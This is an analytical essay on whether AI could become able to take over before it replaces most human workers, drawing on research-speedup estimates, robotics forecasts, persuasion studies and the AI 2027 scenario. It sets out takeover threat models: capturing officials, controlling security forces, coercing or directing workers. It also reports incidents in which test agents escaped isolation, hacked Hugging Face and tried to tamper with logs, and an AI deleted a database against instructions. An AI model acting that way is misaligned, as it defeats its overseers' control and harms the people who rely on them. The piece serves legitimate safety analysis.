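Low displacement today is also compatible with almost any length of adoption. Suppose AI does 1 percent of all work now and its share follows a logistic curve. If the share takes 32 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, as the history of electric motors implies, AI will reach half of all work in about 33 years. If that rise takes eight years, AI will reach half in about eight, and if it takes two, in about two. An economist who measured only today's 1 percent could not tell which of these cases was true. How fast the share is growing would be much more informative,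 but the current studies are too recent and their measures too different to show this.

### AI companies use new models at once

The delay is much shorter at the companies that build the models. Their employees know the tools, don't need anyone to approve a purchase, and can get access before the public does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that these companies work with unreleased models that are stronger than any their customers can buy. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it.)

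In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Use of the agents is growing faster in research than in the company's other teams. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The agents do three days of work for every day that human researchers do, according to the company's figures in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026).

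Anthropic's programmers have changed their habits just as quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI might write longer code than people would. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

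Even at OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI's November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measured where the company's agents remain unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

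Judging by METR's tasks, public models succeed about half the time on jobs nearly ten times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes the same comparison at a stricter success rate of 80 percent. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and people may delegate them with vaguer instructions. These comparisons are a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of displacement capability. But they do not show that AI has little effect on research, since an agent that finishes half of its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time.

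Cost is another reason AI companies are ahead. Some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, a milder version of the very high costs Kokotajlo imagined for early AI. An AI company may find this spending worthwhile if the agents help it finish the next model a little sooner.

### How much faster research has become at Anthropic

The best evidence about the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

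METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest set of figures.

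| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | Near 1.3 or 3 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The figure is lower with other companies' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later growth look too fast. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

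An AI company can speed up its progress by buying more chips or hiring more people, as well as by using AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

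Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative so that other AI developers wouldn't see it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The claim that progress has sped up is well supported, but readers have to trust METR on how much of the speedup is due to AI. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump.

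The help that researchers get from AI must be larger than the overall speedup. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their usual amount. If computing power normally contributes only half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress has to rise by a factor of 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.

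Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor:

research output = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, labor has to become four times as productive to double research output, and nine times to triple it. Cotra adds an allowance for good ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at a roughly tenfold increase in labor productivity. Anthropic employees had informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own productivity and each step in Cotra's calculation depends on an assumption. With a total speedup of only 1.3 times, the same method would give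 a much smaller number.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed a separate early warning threshold.

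### What faster research does to the window

Davidson assumed in his model of takeoff that researchers would adopt AI without delay. That assumption now looks close to correct inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is clearly wrong for the 6,000 firms in the executives' survey. AI can therefore keep improving while adoption lags in the wider economy, which makes it more likely that AI could take over before it replaces human workers.

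Suppose that at the old pace of research, AI would have become able to displace workers in six years and to take over in eight. If adoption took eighteen months, AI would be doing most of the work after seven and a half years, before a takeover became feasible. If research instead runs at twice the old pace from today, the two capabilities arrive after three and four years, and AI does most of the work after four and a half. People would then still be doing most of the work for six months after a takeover became feasible. With a five-year adoption lag, this window would lengthen from three years to four. Both changes occur because the time between the two capabilities halves while the lag stays the same.

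Research at AI companies still depends partly on the wider economy, because training and experiments require a great deal of money and customers provide some of it. If firms stopped buying AI, AI companies would have to spend less on chips, and takeover capability would probably come later. But customers can pay for a lot of research without replacing their workers. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, even though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They also find that investment in data centers has surged and raised the prices of memory chips and other parts enough to push up headline inflation. Christiano expected AI spending to affect the economy early in this way.

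The twofold speedup applies to well-specified tasks and might not apply equally to everything a takeover would require. An AI that plans against human opposition has to judge people and decide when to act, and nobody can check such choices automatically during training. If judgment keeps improving more slowly than coding, *S* will move earlier by less than the benchmarks suggest. The same weakness would delay *D* in any job that depends on judgment, so the window could become shorter or longer.

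## Whether a takeover needs only capability while humans run the economy

Faster research inside AI companies opens the window earlier only if a takeover doesn't also depend on adoption. The timing model has mostly assumed it doesn't. But AI runs on chips in data centers that people build, power and repair, and it can act only through the systems and people it can reach. If AI could not take over until machines had replaced those people, it might already be running most of the economy by then, leaving no window for a takeover before AI replaces human workers.

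Critics can make this objection and still accept that AI could become extremely capable. A model that plans better than any general still can't replace a burnt-out electrical transformer. It gets permissions and the means to act physically only when people deploy it, and people who don't yet rely on it can withdraw both.

### How many people AI needs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, debate when AI could do without people altogether. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. To replace that guess with a count, Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain from mine to data center and tally the workers.

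Lee thinks the last few workers would be the hardest to replace. Someone has to climb telephone poles, connect cables in crawl spaces, and be present at a particular mine in Chile when a machine needs help. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job and still need a person nearby for the rest. Lee also sees unwritten knowledge as an obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that an intelligent enough AI could work out much of it by trial and error.

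Cotra proposed *self-sufficient AI* as a milestone in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to give forecasters a clearer target than AGI. Her test is whether the AI population could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the systems might multiply by making their software more efficient, so the same chips could run more copies. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make it into chips, build data centers and find new sources of power. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will do so within ten. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

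Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI could run power stations with robots, but people still ran them. If everyone died, the AI would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition. She expects the AI industry to adopt AI quickly, so she thinks the ability and the deployment would arrive close together.

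Lee's doubts are mostly about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The technology worked, but the robots are still not everywhere, probably because they need repairs and human help and the profit on each delivery is small. Robots that replaced people entirely would also need far better hands. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks robots' limited intelligence is probably a bigger problem than their bodies. Factories already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI might make them useful.

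Much of this disagreement is about how fast the number of robots will grow. Suppose 10,000 useful robots exist today and AI would need 20 million, or eleven doublings, to replace the people it depends on. With one doubling a year, AI would have enough robots in 11 years, close to Cotra's forecast. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. At that pace, eleven doublings would take 66 years, longer than Lee's median.

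Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI labor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy. Both estimates describe growth after machines have taken over the work of making machines. They are weaker evidence about how long it would take to reach that point, because people would still have to build the first few million robots.

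### AI research could be automatic before chip production is

In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra also proposes thresholds for the stages before full automation, based on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output.

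Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and harvesters, but those machines need people to run them, so without people yields would fall by 100 percent. Chess has passed supremacy, because a person on a computer's team adds only delay and expense.

For a worked example, take an AI company whose people and AI systems together make 100 units of research progress a year. (A unit can stand for more real progress at each later stage.)

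| Stage of AI research | Progress with AI alone | Progress with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

At adequacy, the company would still lose 98 percent of its progress without people. At parity, it would lose 70 percent without people and 75 percent without AI. Cotra has elsewhere called research "fully automated" once removing the technical staff would slow it by less than 25 percent, which falls between parity and supremacy.

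Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it already has. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could only just manage it. She expects parity about two years after adequacy and supremacy within another year.

Cotra applies the same thresholds to AI *production*, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories and power plants. Production adequacy is roughly the same as self-sufficiency, and Cotra expects it to come after research supremacy. Once AI reaches research supremacy, it could learn physical skills from very little data, but people would still have to deploy it widely and manufacture enough robots.

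The window depends on the gap between research supremacy and production adequacy. Suppose AI research reaches supremacy in 2031 and AI production reaches adequacy in 2035. For four years, AI would improve faster without human researchers than with them, yet every data center would eventually shut down if the electricians and technicians stopped coming to work. An AI that seized control in 2032 would have to keep those people working.

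A takeover that had to wait until 2035 could still come before AI replaced most workers. AI doesn't need automated schools, restaurants or hospitals to sustain itself, so it might become self-sufficient while most people still had jobs. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, questioned whether the chips and energy that AI needs can be separated from the rest of the economy, since every component has its own suppliers. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do the many small jobs nobody had bothered to automate. But robots that could do all those jobs could probably do most other physical work too, and the rest of the economy might be automated soon after.

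### How much adoption each kind of takeover requires

An AI that killed every human before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. According to The Sociable, a technology site, RAND researchers concluded that to threaten humanity with extinction, AI would need to have extinction as its objective, be integrated with key cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment), be able to survive without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people. Integration and survival without maintainers, at least, require a lot of adoption. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore maintenance, but most arguments for expecting AI to seek power also imply that it would have a reason to survive.

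A RAND scientist argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction wouldn't be that easy. Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that an AI already in control would not need to act quickly. People could lose control long before anyone died, so the difficulty of killing everyone is a poor guide to when a takeover becomes feasible.

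AI might also hold lasting control while people went on doing the physical work. Cotra finds this plausible, since human rulers have always lived off other people's labor. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as they were told, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he doubts that people would put up with it.

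For this kind of control, AI needs some way to stop millions of workers from refusing together. That probably means control over communications, police and armed forces, or the loyalty of the people who run them. These institutions employ a small part of the workforce, so AI could gain control of them while humans still did most of the work in the rest of the economy. But people guard them closely, and an AI can't take control of them just by being clever in a laboratory. This is probably the most difficult objection to the window, because an AI could have every intellectual ability and still have no soldiers.

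Reaching a point of no return requires the least adoption, because AI would not have to govern anyone. It could, for example, shape the next generation of AI systems while its developer and a few officials trusted it. The developer would have to use the AI for its own research, as AI companies already do with each new model, and the officials would have to believe what they hear about it. Almost no one else would need to use AI at all.

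### Paying, persuading and coercing people

AI without robots could get physical work done by directing people. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be the first stage of rapid industrial growth. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would tell each worker what to do next. They estimate that better-directed workers would double physical output, better-run organizations would triple it, and an influx of former office workers would double it again, raising output about tenfold in total. This stage requires only better thinking from AI, so it could begin before useful robots exist.

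An AI with money could therefore hire much of the labor it lacked. But large payrolls are visible, employers and banks would have to cooperate, and workers who learned what they were building could quit. Payment works best for an AI that people think is on their side. And by the time an AI employed millions of people, humans would no longer fully run the economy.

Whether an AI could coerce the people it needs depends on how many it needs. It could hardly threaten tens of millions of people in secret. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, so she wants to track the number as automation spreads.

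Persuasion is the route with the most evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

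AI won largely by producing more text. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

People have to be willing to have such a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had 3,160 people use a chatbot they built for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, although a broader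 index showed a small effect. One openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the message, but this only partly explains why the group moved less. Velez and colleagues estimate that even those who did encounter it moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

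These results make it unlikely that a chatbot could secretly persuade a whole population to accept AI control, at least by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. They are less reassuring about a small group of officials. An official who asks an AI for advice about AI policy has already raised the subject, and may read its long reports every day, so the AI would not face the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues found. But officials also have rival advisers and much more at stake than someone deciding what to do with £1. Neither experiment tested whether AI could persuade anyone to give it power.

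### The economy in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a takeover in enough detail to show how these kinds of dependence might fit together. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on automating its own research. Their median forecasts were later than the dates in the story, and they wrote a second ending in which humans keep control.

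In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than its typical employee, and companies nearly stop hiring new programmers. OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the company, and by September they are better at AI research than any human. Researchers find evidence that the latest model is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. By December that model's successor is advising members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders.

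At this point the AI could plausibly attempt an open coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to gain influence gradually. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

The scenario doesn't give the share of jobs or industry that AI has automated by then. Remote work is changing quickly, but the robot factories don't exist yet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he expects most people to be doing their jobs in mostly the same way as today when AI becomes superintelligent inside the companies. If so, AI would have displaced far fewer than half of workers by that point. Displacement lags behind AI capability because the scenario has weak limits on AI progress and stronger limits on automating the economy. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, draws this distinction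 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*.

The AI gains physical capacity only afterwards, with human help. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI directs displaced workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a "moist robot". By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. At that rate, building 20 million would take 20 months, but output keeps growing in the scenario, so it would take less time. By late 2029 most people are obsolete, and in 2030 the AI kills them.

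If the window opens in December 2027 and closes in late 2029, there are about two years in which a takeover could pass the point of no return while people still run the economy. The same story has no such window for extinction. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them, and by then people no longer run the economy.

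The speed of the robot buildup is the most doubtful part. Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from the conversion of factories in the Second World War and guessed that superintelligent managers could go about five times faster. Asked how much lobbying, regulation and human slowness would delay the buildup, Kokotajlo answered "enormously", and said that was why it took a whole year. Lee would allow 10 to 20 years for a similar expansion. A slower buildup would postpone extinction but would not change the events of December 2027, because they don't involve robots.

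They do involve adoption, though. OpenBrain lets the AI run its research and cybersecurity, and the government lets it advise the people in charge. If the company had confined the AI to a few closely supervised experiments, the AI would have been just as intelligent but would have had far less opportunity to take over. The scenario is consistent with a takeover that comes before mass automation but depends on adoption as well as capability.

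### Whether low adoption protects people

An economy that has adopted little AI gives a hostile system less to control. Workers still know how to do their jobs, so they could switch AI off and keep working. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, officials who have used the AI for a few months would find losing it as disabling as working without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. People are more likely to switch AI off on weak evidence if doing so is less disruptive, and early evidence will probably be weak.

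Low adoption could also leave defenders too slow to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the technological and political history of the last century happening ten times faster, while human thought and official schedules do not speed up. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. A government that investigated a suspicious AI system at its usual pace would similarly have too little time to respond if the system were improving every week.

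Which effect is larger depends on where people use AI. Keeping it out of power grids and weapons reduces what it could seize, but keeping it out of security monitoring may only help an attacker. Defensive AI is useful only if people can trust it, however. OpenBrain puts its AI in charge of cybersecurity because of its superhuman hacking ability, so the system that might attempt a takeover also controls the defenses against one. It is probably safest to use AI heavily for detection, with systems independent of the one they watch, and to keep manual control of anything physical.

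Low adoption protects best against extinction and open rule over human workers, since both require AI to reach far beyond its developer. It does much less to prevent a point of no return, because the organizations that matter most for that are AI companies, which adopt AI first.

### How the start of the window moves

The timing model can include this dependence by splitting *S*, the date of takeover capability, into two parts. Let *A* be the date when AI has the necessary abilities, and let *K* be the number of years until people have given it the access and physical support that a takeover requires. Then *S* = *A* + *K*, and the length of the window is

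*D* + *L* − *A* − *K*

If AI gets the abilities for a takeover in the same year that it becomes able to do most paid work, *A* and *D* cancel and the window lasts *L* − *K* years. There is then a window if AI gets what it needs for a takeover sooner than it spreads through the economy.

Suppose both abilities arrive in 2030 and the economy takes eight years to adopt AI, so that AI does most of the work from 2038. The values of *K* below are illustrative.

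| What the takeover requires | *K* | Window opens | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust inside an AI company and among a few officials | 1 year | 2031 | 7 years |
| Control of communications and security forces | 3 years | 2033 | 5 years |
| Automated AI production, separate from the wider economy | 6 years | 2036 | 2 years |
| Automation of nearly the whole economy | 10 years | 2040 | None |

The first value is the easiest to defend, because AI companies use new models immediately. The second could be much longer, because armed forces buy technology slowly. Even in *AI 2027*, procurement rules delay the Department of Defense. A war or an arms race could shorten the delay.

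The last two rows depend on whose forecast about robots is right. If Cotra is right, AI production could be automated within about a decade, and a window for extinction is possible as long as the rest of the economy automates more slowly. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and keep people for the remainder. Then AI would be doing most of the work long before it could survive without people, and it could not kill everyone and survive until well after the window had closed. AI could still have passed the point of no return decades earlier, while people were doing nearly all the work.

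## What the order of events changes for warning and preparation

A window in which AI is able to take over but people still do most of the work gives people less warning but more power to act on it. Suppose such a window opens in 2032. Most voters have jobs, and workers could keep the hospitals and power stations running without AI, but nothing in the employment figures has given people a reason to worry. If adoption had been fast enough to prevent a window, people would already have lived through mass unemployment and wouldn't need convincing that AI was powerful. By then, though, a strike would achieve little, and switching AI off might stop food deliveries.

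### Three paths to superintelligence

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, argues that people planning for advanced AI pay too little attention to which of its big effects will come first. Early changes affect who holds power, how people think about AI and which tools they have when later changes arrive. The essay compares three hypothetical paths.

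On the *silent intelligence explosion* path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. The world then suddenly faces superintelligent agents that may not obey anyone, while governments still work much as they do today. The most important preparation would be for automating safety research. Preparing for a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period might also be worthwhile. Work on most other problems could wait, because superintelligent AI could help with them if developers had made it safe.

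On the *turbocharged economy* path, AI first raises growth across many industries. Firms learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents about as capable as people, some owners become extremely rich, and many workers lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later, perhaps under very different governments. Useful preparation would include legal rules for human-level agents and ways to stop a small elite from gaining too much power.

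The *epistemics first* path begins with changes in how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. People who used good AI systems would understand their situation better than anyone can now, and large groups might reach agreements that are impossible today. But AI assistants could also mislead millions of people at once, so preparation would include finding ways to measure how trustworthy these tools are.

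The silent path almost by definition has a window in which AI could take over before it replaces human workers, since AI has barely changed the economy when superintelligence arrives. The turbocharged path may have a short window or none. The epistemics first path could easily have one, because people might ask AI for advice about everything while still doing jobs such as driving buses.

Forethought considers two reasons to plan mainly for the silent path and finds neither very convincing. The first is that AGI might come too quickly for other AI technologies to develop and spread. But AI systems already seemed close to causing major changes in 2025, technology rarely improves in large jumps, and adoption can be swift once a product is good enough. The second is that a few researchers might make an unusually large difference because hardly anyone else would be paying attention. But researchers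 often don't seem well placed to help on the silent path. They may have more influence over early changes on the other paths, which are easier to predict and which nobody can work on later. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to imagine than a world that AI has already transformed.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will have had only modest effects by the time it is superintelligent, but weaker reasons to doubt that there will be a window. Only the point about swift adoption concerns who does the work, and so far few firms have reported any effect on employment.

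### Which warnings would still arrive

Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, because governments measure it every month and it directly affects voters. If AI could take over before it replaced most workers, this warning would come too late. Even in time, it would be incomplete, because unemployment shows that AI is capable, not that it might disobey. People who had lost their jobs might demand higher benefits rather than better control of AI.

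Unemployment is not among the five conditions that Kokotajlo uses to define a slow takeoff in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. They concern the "crucial period" before the first point of no return that AI might cause:

- **Warning shots:** smaller failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- **Varied systems:** the important AI systems are not all versions of the same model.
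- **Risk awareness:** many more people are very worried about AI.
- **Many actors:** several projects share the lead.
- **General upheaval:** the world is already strange, and important things are happening fast.

All five conditions can be present before economic growth speeds up, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of slow deployment. But he designed the scenario to make that point, so it doesn't show how likely each condition is.

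Warning shots are the most likely to occur, because they require only that an AI system has enough access to do some damage, not that any firm has replaced its workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that happened during testing at OpenAI. The company had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

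Larger failures would be more persuasive. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes small "deviations" from "bounded" loss of control. In one deviation, an AI system deleted a database despite instructions not to modify the code. A bounded loss of control would cost at least about $1.4 billion, but people could still contain it. Of the twelve concrete scenarios Apollo found in the literature, eight were bounded and four were worse. The count only reflects what writers imagine, but in most of their scenarios people would survive to learn from the failure.

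A warning shot might do little by itself to slow the race to build AGI, according to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the model, each developer compares the value of winning with the value of following, and a disaster would lower both by the same amount. Suppose that winning safely is worth 100, following safely is worth 0, and whoever wins, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −500 to each developer. Winning is then worth 40 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500) and following is worth −50 (−0.1 × 500), so winning is better by 90. If a warning shot convinces everyone that a disaster would be worth −5,000, both values fall by 450 and winning is still better by 90.

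A warning can speed up the race if each developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent when the rival wins, winning is better than losing by 140 when a disaster means a loss of 500, and by 590 when it means a loss of 5,000. However, a warning shot would probably also convince developers that disaster is more likely than they had thought. If they put the chance at 50 percent whoever wins, winning is better by only 50. Developers would still have a reason to race, so a warning shot would help most if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for damage.

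The other conditions are less certain. The variety of AI systems and the number of leading projects depend on how many companies can build the best models, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily reduce either. An intelligence explosion might reduce both, because one company could turn a small lead into a very large one. Awareness could come from warning shots or the success of weaker AI. General upheaval is the condition most likely to be missing. People who still have the same jobs may see little reason to give their government emergency powers over AI companies, even if research inside those companies has become very strange.

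The most useful warnings may therefore come from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This increase would not have shown up in employment statistics, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, along with the pace of AI progress and any incidents involving internal systems.

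Governments would also have to decide in advance how to respond to the figures. Chan and colleagues use estimates of how much extra research effort improves AI to calculate that progress might become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated, if nothing else slowed it. They stress that their estimates are very uncertain. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a legislature that began drafting a law after the warning would almost certainly finish too late.

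### What people can do while they run the economy

People have a lot of leverage when companies and governments need them. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. As Duvenaud said in an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that labor has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70 percent. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies.

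Most of this leverage works too slowly to stop a sudden takeover. A boycott may take months to hurt a company, and the next election may be years away. Wages hardly help. Votes could matter a lot earlier, since voters can elect a government that regulates AI companies, but only if they are worried before an attempt. Working institutions are more useful during an attempt. A government that still has competent engineers and police can disconnect a data center within hours if somebody warns it in time.

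Refusing to work could be powerful against an AI that still needs people to maintain its chips and power supply. But workers would have to know about the takeover to strike against it. If an AI controlled a government through officials who trusted it, technicians would have the same managers and pay as before. Soldiers who got their orders from a familiar general would have no particular reason to refuse.

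The same leverage is more useful against a gradual loss of influence, because people have years to use it, but it weakens as AI replaces them. Mowshowitz expects AI to end up with all the leverage that people now get from strikes, votes, rebellion and being needed for work. Duvenaud thinks governments might also restrict protest. Today most people have jobs and can't block roads all day, but if 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do, a government might conclude that it couldn't survive without limiting their freedom.

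It would therefore be wise to settle who owns AI, and how to tax it, while workers can still influence the decision by striking. Redistribution alone may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on government payments, the state will have economic power over them instead of the other way around.

### Whether gradual disempowerment can wait

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Once the danger of a takeover is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems would resist any attempt to do so. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to see what was going wrong. They would understand the problem much better than anyone does today, have a strong incentive to solve it, and be able to use advanced AI to help.

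Davidson also doubts that the gradual route would disempower everyone. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned it. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. Power might still end up with a very small group, which he considers a serious danger, but he sees no reason for that group to give up control as well. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

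Another argument for waiting is that superintelligence would probably arrive before the gradual process had gone far. If firms needed ten years to replace most workers and superintelligence came after three, AI would either take over or help to solve the problem long before people became economically irrelevant. Similarly, Davidson argues that the gradual route differs most from a sudden takeover if AI is safe enough not to seize power but still serves people badly. That combination might not last if millions of superintelligent AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, spent years working on alignment.

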